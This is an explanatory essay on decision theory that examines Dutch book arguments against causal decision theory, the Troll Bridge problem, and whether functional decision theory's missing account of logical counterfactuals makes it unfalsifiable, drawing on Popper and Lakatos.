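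Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, find a simpler case, which they call Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys, it contains the money with a probability of only 25%, so he can expect

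0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

EDT and FDT tell the buyer to keep his money. A CDT buyer reasons from the probabilities he holds before choosing. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so she filled at least one. His probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys a box.

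This is only a loss on average, so a causal theorist might object that it uses the wrong kind of average. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to avoid Tuesday's offer. He knows that otherwise he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

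### Replies from causal theorists

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection causal theorists could make that nobody can predict him well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The box the buyer chooses is then worth $0.945 on average, while by his own calculation at least one box is worth $1.05 or more. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A buyer who tosses a coin is harder to predict, but standard CDT never requires him to toss one, and the seller could empty both boxes if she sees him do it.

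A causal theorist might also accept Monday's payment. She already thinks it can be rational to pay for a commitment before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes the forecast, and to want to break the commitment afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the forecast, which happens in between, explains this change of mind. In their case, the seller made her prediction on Sunday, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer evaluates Tuesday's act differently only because it has become his present choice.

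The normative premise is that a rational agent shouldn't choose a sequence of acts that is certain to leave her worse off than another sequence available to her. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* explains why this premise is awkward for a causal theorist. Her simplest argument for two-boxing is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences. The causal theorist can reply that nobody performs a sequence all at once. On Monday, the buyer can't choose what he will do on Tuesday, and given what he will do then, paying $0.20 is the better option.

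Philosophers also disagree about when a sure loss reveals a fault. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that an agent is incoherent if and only if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. By this test, the traditional arguments for the laws of probability succeed, but a similar argument for Reflection, a principle about trusting one's future beliefs, fails. The buyer's beliefs on Monday may obey all the laws of probability even though he expects to make a purchase that he now regards as bad.

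Other replies change CDT. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, discusses a similar case from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which CDT seems to recommend a risky option over a safe one, and shows that it does so only if the agent is risk-neutral. Oesterheld and Conitzer also stipulate a risk-neutral buyer, so a causal theorist could try the same defence here. They also suggest that the buyer could consider several probability distributions and judge each act by the worst of them. He would then decline both boxes in Adversarial Offer and still take both in Newcomb's problem.

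Choosing a whole policy by its causal effects helps only in some cases. On Monday, a buyer who does this sees that refusing both offers is better than paying $0.20, so he avoids the certain loss. But if he faces only Tuesday's offer, he has no earlier chance to choose a policy, and he still buys a box. His choices can also depend on trivial details. Suppose he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. He takes one box if he chose his policy when making Thursday's decision, but he might take two if he never had that decision to make.

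Oesterheld and Conitzer call Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It is a serious problem for a CDT agent who is predictable and risk-neutral, because she could avoid the loss by walking away, whereas walking away in Newcomb's problem wouldn't get her the missing million. But modified versions of CDT decline the boxes in Adversarial Offer and still two-box in Newcomb's problem, so the example doesn't refute everything causal theorists care about.

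The other theories are also vulnerable to arguments of this kind. Conitzer used the Sleeping Beauty problem to construct a Dutch book against some followers of EDT. In this problem, a coin toss determines whether Beauty wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier awakening. People disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of a half or a third when she wakes. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a sure loss for CDT agents who answer a third. Combined with an older argument against those who answer a half, it gives another Dutch book against CDT.

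### Combining the Dutch book with Troll Bridge

Demski's arguments about bets and about the bridge seem to conflict. An agent avoids the Dutch book only if her counterfactual expectations match her conditional ones, as they do in EDT. But an EDT agent who respects proofs refuses to cross the bridge.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree without the agent calculating one from the other. An agent might have a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing, and act on it even under the supposition that PA has proved crossing to be bad. Under that supposition, she still crosses because crossing looks good to her, so the troll leaves the bridge alone. A PA proof that crossing is bad then no longer implies that crossing is bad, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and her conditional expectation for crossing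 can also be 10. Since the two expectations match, the bookmaker can't profit from her either.

This shows that the two requirements are compatible in one case, where Demski stipulates the right counterfactual expectations. He hasn't yet constructed a general method for an agent to arrive at them. The requirements also leave much of the original dispute open, since they don't determine whether an agent should pay Omega in counterfactual mugging.

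## Does the missing account of logical counterfactuals make the framework unfalsifiable?

Getting advice from FDT requires both its rule for choosing an output and an account of what would be true if the output were different. If the advice is absurd, a supporter can keep the rule and blame the account. Because nobody has written out a full account, she can do this every time. Critics conclude that no case could count against the framework.

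The falsifiability requirement comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. Decision theories don't predict observations, but we can still ask what bad advice, or what theorem, would make a supporter abandon such a theory.

A theory isn't flawed just because it needs extra assumptions. Astronomers predict a planet's path from the law of gravity and a list of the bodies near it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept the law and proposed that the list was missing a planet. They calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to that spot. Critics of FDT complain that nobody can check its counterfactuals separately, the way astronomers could check for Neptune with a telescope.

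### Nationality, lesions and calculators

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill writes that without an account of its counterfactuals, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". His first example is a predictor who looks only at nationality. In this example, Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, so the predictor fills box B for Scots and leaves it empty for the English. She doesn't run the agent's algorithm or anything like it, so on the most natural reading of FDT, her forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, and an FDT agent takes both boxes.

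MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. A predictor might go by someone's past choices, or paint the transparent box that person's favorite color to make it harder to leave behind. If he is right, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of one-boxing was a main reason for proposing FDT.

The example is weaker if the agent knows how the predictor works. A Scot who knows that the prediction depends only on her nationality learns nothing about the box from her choice, so even an EDT agent would take both boxes, as in Wells's Bluecomb. But a supporter who wanted to recommend one-boxing could still say that the prediction depends on the agent's function in some sense yet to be explained, and nobody could refute the claim.

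An early draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* shows how much room the missing account leaves for judgment. Levinstein and Soares imagine a predictor who goes only by eye color, and say that an FDT agent should take both boxes. They also imagine a Death who finds people by looking them up in an appointment book. Death knows nothing about the agent's algorithm, yet they count his location as dependent on it, because a reliable book lists "Damascus" only if her procedure outputs "stay". The two cases seem different, since the book tracks her personally and eye color doesn't. But a predictor who goes by her past choices falls somewhere between them. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that there is not yet a full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough to count.

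MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice must change abruptly. In one case, a lesion makes people inclined to one-box and also puts money in the box through a purely physical process. An FDT agent takes both boxes. In another case, a person examines the lesion, sees that the agent will one-box, and puts the money in. FDT's supporters will presumably recommend one-boxing here. There are intermediate cases in which the person only half understands what he is doing, and somewhere among them a tiny change must reverse the advice.

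Demski replies that every theory has thresholds. An agent who maximizes expected utility switches acts when one option's value rises from just below the other's to just above it. That is less troubling than MacAskill's series, because the two options are almost equally good at the point where she switches. An FDT agent could get the same result by being unsure whether the forecast depends on her function. Let d be her probability that it does. With a 99% predictor, one-boxing gains her $979,000 if the forecast depends on her and loses her $1,000 if it doesn't, so she one-boxes when

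d × $979,000 − (1 − d) × $1,000 > 0,

which means when d is above about one in a thousand. At that point she is indifferent, and nothing jumps. This answer works only if there is a fact for her to be unsure about.

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means what it means to us, the calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign. If the foreigners use the sign for positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm as ours. He thinks nothing in the two machines determines which description is correct. And if any mapping between physical states and computations counts, part of the American economy might happen to match an agent's algorithm, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

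The calculators may not be a problem for an FDT agent, since both displays depend on the same sum under either description. The economy is a harder problem. A reader of the "not even wrong" critique discussed below suggests using the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation, and would call the calculators one algorithm with different labels. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* is less ambitious and counts two algorithms as equivalent if someone can build a translation between them, which for the calculators only requires changing a sign. Demski says he already needs facts about which computation is running to say which systems can suffer, but this will persuade only people who already think that suffering depends on computation.

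### "Not even wrong"

In his June 2026 critique, Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that FDT gives almost no guidance, because it requires the agent to know how other mathematical functions would differ if hers did. The other function might belong to her brother, to a slightly newer version of the same AI model, or to a nearly exact copy of her. He sees no way for such questions to have answers. He concludes that FDT gives no guidance even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

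He tries two repairs. In the first, the agent asks what she would expect if she learned that her algorithm outputs "one-box". But suppose the predictor checks only for a gene that is common among two-boxers. Learning that she one-boxes would suggest that she lacks the gene and will be rich, so she takes one box, which FDT is not supposed to recommend. This repair turns FDT into updateless EDT. In the second, she considers only what she would learn about other algorithms. But suppose, in a version of the smoking lesion, that a program detects the lesion, damages people's health, and makes them more likely to smoke. Her own output is evidence about the program's output, so she doesn't smoke, which again is not what FDT is supposed to recommend. He concludes that FDT needs a kind of influence between algorithms that is not just correlation, and he doubts that such influence exists.

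Bentham's Bulldog's arguments are strong where the predictor uses a rough model of the agent. They don't apply to exact copies, because any sensible account of logical counterfactuals would treat the copies' outputs as matching. FDT therefore gives definite advice in the twin prisoner's dilemma, and also in Bomb if the predictor simulates the agent exactly and the simulation sees the bomb. Bentham's Bulldog later calls FDT's advice in Bomb crazy. He can consistently hold that FDT gives bad advice in a few cases and no advice in the rest, but then FDT is falsifiable, since he thinks one of those cases refutes it.

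Demski's answer to the nationality predictor most invites the charge of unfalsifiability. He is happy to treat such challenges as "extra requirements for the behavior of logical counterfactuals" rather than objections to the project. He also allows that two-boxing may be correct against such a predictor, or that the forecast may depend slightly on the agent. If the agent two-boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots heard as children, perhaps those Scots would choose differently if she did. An engineer can reasonably keep all these answers open while designing something, but as long as they are open, the case can't count against the design. Demski says the missing account would seem damning if some other approach could avoid the difficulty, but he doesn't think any can.

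### Would a theory of counterpossibles help?

Philosophers disagree about "counterpossibles", which are counterfactuals whose first half is impossible, such as "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger." On the standard account, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in all the closest possible worlds where its first half holds. No possible world contains a squared circle, so the claim about Hobbes is true by default, just as "all the unicorns in the stable are asleep" is true if the stable has no unicorns. "Vacuists" accept that every counterpossible is true for this reason. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* lists Popper as an early vacuist and Lewis and Williamson as later ones. "Nonvacuists" think some counterpossibles, including the one about Hobbes, are false.

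Vacuism would give a UDT agent no basis for comparing her options. If her program outputs "one-box", then "if it output 'two-box', I would get $1,000" and "if it output 'two-box', I would get $1,001,000" would both be true. Williamson argues that careful reasoning supports vacuism. Suppose someone answers "11" to "What is 5 + 7?" and then claims that if 5 + 7 were 13, he would have been right. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps 0 would be 1. Getting no answers right would then be the same as getting one right, so his claim would be true. Similar steps would make a payoff of nothing equal to a payoff of a million dollars.

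But vacuism is a view about what English conditionals mean. A UDT agent can accept it and take her probabilities from a game tree or a graph that she doesn't describe using such conditionals. She could then no longer claim that she is just asking, as anyone would, what would happen if she chose differently.

Nonvacuism permits the counterfactuals that UDT needs but does not determine which of them are true. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) adds impossible worlds to the standard account. Ordinary logic applies at the possible worlds, but at an impossible world the modeler assigns a truth value to each sentence directly. "The program outputs 'two-box'" can therefore be true at one impossible world where box B is empty and at another where box B is full. A further relation picks out the worlds that count as otherwise like ours. FDT needs this relation to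 pick the first world, but the logic works equally well if it picks the second.

Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, narrow the choice somewhat by separating worlds that break only metaphysical laws from worlds that break the laws of logic. If gold had atomic number 50, they say, it would still be a metal, and we can reason about that world with classical logic. In worlds that break the laws of logic, truth values are again unconstrained. In both groups, something outside the logic has to select the relevant worlds.

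Mathematicians reason about impossible cases. To prove there is no largest prime, they show what would follow if there were one. Nonvacuists say that mathematicians hold the rest of arithmetic fixed while they do this. An FDT agent also has to hold most of arithmetic fixed, but she must let the predictor's calculation change with hers, and ordinary mathematical practice gives no rule for what else should change. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several readings of the supposition that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Taken literally, the supposition implies that no number equals itself. On another reading, addition is a slightly different operation. MacAskill uses the same sum and imagines that if the laws of nature were built on such mathematics, there would be no atoms and no choice would be worth anything.

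Intuitions about programs don't settle the matter either. Kocurek describes an example from David Vander Laan in which a student's program searches for a contradiction in PA and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The claim that PA would be consistent if the program printed this sounds false. Here people reason backwards from the program's output to whether PA is consistent. In the counterexample to the conjecture about proof length, the same backward step, from an agent's act to the inconsistency of PA, seemed to be a mistake. An account of logical counterfactuals would have to explain the difference.

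Computer scientists have an exact theory for one kind of counterpossible. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. But computer scientists can prove which other unsolvable problems would become solvable if they had the answers to the halting problem. The philosopher Matthias Jenny argues that claims of this kind are counterpossibles and that some are false. They show that a theory of impossible suppositions can give definite answers without relying on intuition in each case, though they don't cover what a predictor would have done.

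### Does CDT have the same problem?

Demski repeats Yudkowsky's reply, from his account of timeless decision theory, that CDT also takes its causal graph as given and doesn't explain how to find it. Demski even suggests that a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might more easily learn that it controls both players than that they run on separate computers. Other counterfactuals are also hard to test. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), which develops a mathematical framework for them, grants that nobody can validate counterfactuals in the real world without assumptions.

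Experiments can help with most of the questions a CDT agent needs to answer, but not with FDT's counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Spaces* discusses the statistician Philip Dawid's distinction between the effects of causes and the causes of effects. To find out whether aspirin will cure my headache, I only need to know what happens when people take aspirin, but to find out whether the aspirin I took cured it, I need to know what would have happened if I hadn't taken it. A CDT agent mostly needs answers to the first kind of question.

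Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT involves impossible cases, because the agent imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, saying that a causal theorist who imagines taking one box also imagines her decision function outputting "one-box".

However, determinism causes trouble for CDT that Schwarz takes more seriously. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, he discusses a case from Ahmed. An agent has strong evidence that a deterministic theory, S, states the true laws of nature. Raising her hand will count as affirming S, and lowering it will count as denying S. She wants to affirm truths and deny falsehoods, so it seems obvious that she should raise her hand. Now consider the state of the world 10,000 years ago:

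- Suppose that this state and S together imply that she will lower her hand. If she raises it, S must be false, so she affirms a falsehood. If she lowers it, she at least has a small chance of denying a falsehood.
- Suppose that they don't imply this. If she lowers her hand, S must be false, so she certainly denies a falsehood. If she raises it, she only probably affirms a truth.

Lowering her hand is better either way, and she can't affect the distant past, so CDT seems to recommend denying what she has good reason to believe.

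Causal theorists have several possible responses. The philosopher Cian Dorr holds that if she had acted differently, the distant past would have been different too. Schwarz once proposed using impossible worlds, but is now tempted to say that there is no fact about what she should do, because supposing that she acts differently is undefined in this case. A critic could accuse causal theorists, too, of choosing an account of "would" to suit the verdict they want. But CDT's main formulations agree about Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, so its supporters need the disputed part of their theory only in unusual cases, while FDT's supporters need the disputed part of theirs whenever the predictor isn't an exact copy.

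### Doing without objective counterfactuals

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski compares counterfactuals to prior probabilities. People made progress with probability once they stopped looking for the correct belief in every situation and worked out which combinations of beliefs are coherent. Perhaps an agent can likewise hold almost any counterfactual beliefs that obey a few rules.

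The main rule of the most permissive version is that if an agent believes A would be true if she did B, and she does B, then A must be true. She can therefore refute such a belief by doing B and finding that A is false. But she can't test beliefs about acts she doesn't perform. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer who expects to find $1,000,000 finds it, but she doesn't learn what she would have found by two-boxing. Under the permissive rule, one-boxing and two-boxing can both be rational.

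Demski rejects the permissive version because of his Dutch book argument. He wants additional rules that make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as the agent learns. Those rules would commit the framework to treating two-boxing as irrational in the standard Newcomb's problem.

The comparison with priors has limits. Two people with different priors about a coin will usually come to agree if they watch enough tosses. But Demski notes that experiments alone can't distinguish between hypotheses that say an act's payoff depends on the agent's tendency to choose it. He also admits that more indeterminacy is worse, even though Bayesians already accept some.

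The researcher Jessica Taylor offers two ways to avoid logical counterfactuals. One, "counterfactual nonrealism", holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Before choosing, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can use ordinary "if" claims about the possibilities still open to it. Proof-based UDT works this way, and spurious proofs are one result. Another is that two people may be unable to agree on whether an act was good, because someone with more computing power may already have ruled out a possibility that was open to the agent.

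Taylor prefers her second proposal, "policy-dependent source code". Suppose a robot reads that its code is A and then turns left. Code A always turns left on that input. So if the robot had turned right, its code would have been something else, say B. It would have read B, the programmers would have written B, and a predictor would have examined B. This avoids having to suppose that A gives an output it doesn't give.

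Demski objects that the imagined world may then differ too much from the real one. Suppose turning left has always yielded 10 and turning right 5. A program that learned this and still turned right would be strange, and it might come from a strange world where turning right yields 100. The robot might then turn right to resemble a luckier program. Taylor answers that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect optimizer turning right when left is better.

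Demski's objection rests on a verdict everyone accepts, that 10 is better than 5. But Taylor hasn't specified how likely the strange worlds are, so she could avoid the bad advice by choosing different probabilities. Her proposal removes the contradiction but leaves much of the original freedom to adjust what the theory advises.

### An operational definition

*Operationalizing FDT*, a post from March 2026, tries to reduce that freedom. It suggests finding the graph of logical dependence much as statisticians find causal graphs. If rain causes both wet streets and open umbrellas, then streets and umbrellas are correlated, but the correlation disappears once we know whether it is raining. A graph predicts many such patterns, and we can check them against an agent's probabilities.

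The agent first writes down the relevant logical facts and draws a graph of how she guesses they depend on each other. She then compares the graph's predictions with her probabilities and revises the graph until they match. If she is already certain of the facts, she has no correlations to examine, so she uses her beliefs from before she worked them out. Alternatively, she can treat two facts as related if the shortest arguments for them overlap. To evaluate an output, she forgets what she has observed downstream of it, cuts the output off from its own causes, and calculates what to expect given that output.

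Parfit's hitchhiker shows why the author includes the forgetting. Let rescue be worth 1,000 and the fare cost 1. The agent is already in the city, and in the graph that fact lies downstream of whether her algorithm pays. If she keeps the observation, paying brings 999 and refusing 1,000. If she forgets it, paying brings 999 and refusing 0. Four rules are possible:

| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
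|---|---|---|
| Cut links from the output's causes | refuse | pay |
| Keep those links | refuse (this is EDT) | pay |

The author chooses forgetting to make the agent pay, so the hitchhiker case can't also be evidence for the definition. Treating it as evidence would be a small case of overfitting. The other choice does have further consequences. Suppose an agent has proved that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both, and burning the money doesn't affect whether she dies. If she cuts the links, she keeps her $10; otherwise she burns it. The author is unsure which is right.

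MacAskill's nationality predictor is a better test, since the author didn't build the definition around it. The agent's output and the forecast are correlated, but not once we know her nationality. Two graphs fit this pattern. In the first, nationality affects both the output and the forecast, and an FDT agent takes both boxes. In the second, the output somehow affects nationality, which affects the forecast, and the agent takes one box. If we also know that studying decision theory changes people's choices and is equally common in Scotland and England, we can rule out the second graph, because if choices affected nationality, people who had studied would be more common in one of the two countries. The agent therefore takes both boxes, without needing any intuition about Newcomb's problem.

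The same check seems to give a result that supporters will like less when the predictor uses a simplified model. Suppose the agent's program starts with the same rough calculation as the model, but a further step reverses the result one time in a hundred. That step affects the output but is uncorrelated with the forecast. By the reasoning just used, the output doesn't affect the forecast, so the agent takes both boxes against a predictor who is right 99% of the time. A supporter could accept this. She could instead say that the agent should set the result of the rough calculation rather than its final output, but she would need a reason that also applied to other cases.

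The definition is still incomplete. The author says a proper version would eliminate the intuitive first guess at the graph. The author takes no position on the smoking lesion problem.

### Which versions could fail?

These theories differ in how much someone has to add before they give advice, and so in how easily a case or a proof could count against them:

| Version | What someone must add | What could count against it |
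|---|---|---|
| UDT on game trees | the tree and its probabilities | a case where the best policy prescribes an irrational act |
| Proof-based UDT | the programs and the order of search | a theorem that it chooses the worse act |
| FDT with a supplied graph | the graph | bad advice in a case where everyone accepts the graph |
| FDT as an umbrella term | nearly everything | nothing definite |

UDT on game trees is the version most exposed to counterexamples. Once someone has drawn the tree, anyone can calculate the best policy, so its supporters can't blame the counterfactuals for Bomb and have to defend taking Left. Demski adds that they don't need to exclude unfair problems either, because a game tree can't represent them. However, this version covers only a single player who has no uncertainty about logic. One participant in the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*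 makes a similar distinction, saying that ignoring one's observations fits well with the view that all possible worlds are real, but that it is unclear what view of reality would make sense of logical counterfactuals.

Proof-based UDT is open to criticism in another way, because mathematicians can prove what it does. Its supporters can't attribute its failure in the Troll Bridge problem to a missing definition.

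FDT with a supplied graph gives definite advice after someone has drawn the arrows. Levinstein and Soares use it in XOR Blackmail. A homeowner may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. An EDT agent pays, because once she has the letter, paying is evidence that she has no termites. An FDT agent's graph has no arrow from her output to the termites. If t is the probability of termites, her expected losses are

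- Paying: t × $1,001,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000
- Refusing: t × $1,000,000

Paying costs her $1,000 more than refusing, whatever t is, so she refuses. Anyone who accepts the graph and still thinks she should pay has a counterexample to the framework. In the nationality case, the two sides would first argue about the graph.

### Have the repairs added anything?

Popper allowed scientists to rescue a theory with a new assumption if the assumption made the theory easier to test. He objected to ad hoc rescues, which only explain away a failure. Proposing Neptune was a good rescue because astronomers could look for the planet. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but never found it.

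Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, judged whole series of theories that share a central idea, which he called research programmes. A programme is progressive if its repairs lead to new predictions, some of which succeed, and degenerating if its repairs only accommodate known failures. In decision theory, the closest equivalent to a new prediction is definite advice in a case that nobody had in mind when making the repair, or a general claim that someone might disprove.

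By this standard, Dai's change from choosing acts to choosing policies was a good repair. He made it because of a puzzle about coordinating two answers. Without adjustment, it later gave the right result in the case of the guard and the inmate, where the formal version of FDT failed. It also committed UDT to taking Left in Bomb, long before MacAskill described the case. Whether that counts as a failed prediction depends on whether one thinks taking Left is wrong, but the change clearly made UDT easier to attack.

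"Playing chicken" also added content, since it caused a new failure in the Troll Bridge problem. Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length and its revised version were even bolder, and people found counterexamples to both. People who only wanted to protect a theory would not have published claims that were so easy to refute.

The record since 2017 is weaker. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalization of Dai's UDT and a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. FDT covers more than those theories did, but partly because it leaves more unspecified. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein studied formal definitions precise enough that they could show where one of them failed. Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares relied on graphs that the theorist draws by hand. Their restriction to "fair" problems removes failures without adding any advice about how to act, although they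 announced it in advance.

The 2026 proposals recover some of the lost precision. A pragmatic FDT agent follows CDT's advice and departs from it only when she finds a part of the world that probably computes the same function as she does. So she takes both boxes against the nationality predictor, and her supporters can't later say that the forecast depended on her. But pragmatic FDT abandons logical counterfactuals, which were central to FDT. The operational definition keeps them and adds a check that doesn't rely on verdicts.

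Causal theorists' repairs are just as mixed. Joyce answered Death in Damascus by saying that an agent should keep revising her beliefs as she deliberates. In Levinstein and Soares's version, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1 and survival is worth $1,000. Joyce's agent becomes indifferent between staying and fleeing when she is 50.05% confident that she will stay. She may then pay $1 to flee, although she is certain that Death will be waiting. Joyce's repair therefore has definite consequences that critics can attack, whereas saying that CDT gives no verdict in Ahmed's case about the laws of nature only removes a failure.

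Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a research programme because he thought one could recover after a bad period. For UDT and its relatives, the most important repair is Demski's search for counterfactuals that both avoid his Dutch book and let an agent cross Troll Bridge. If someone proved that no general method could do both, Demski would have to drop one of the two requirements or give up the search, and he couldn't attribute the failure to a missing definition of logical counterfactuals.
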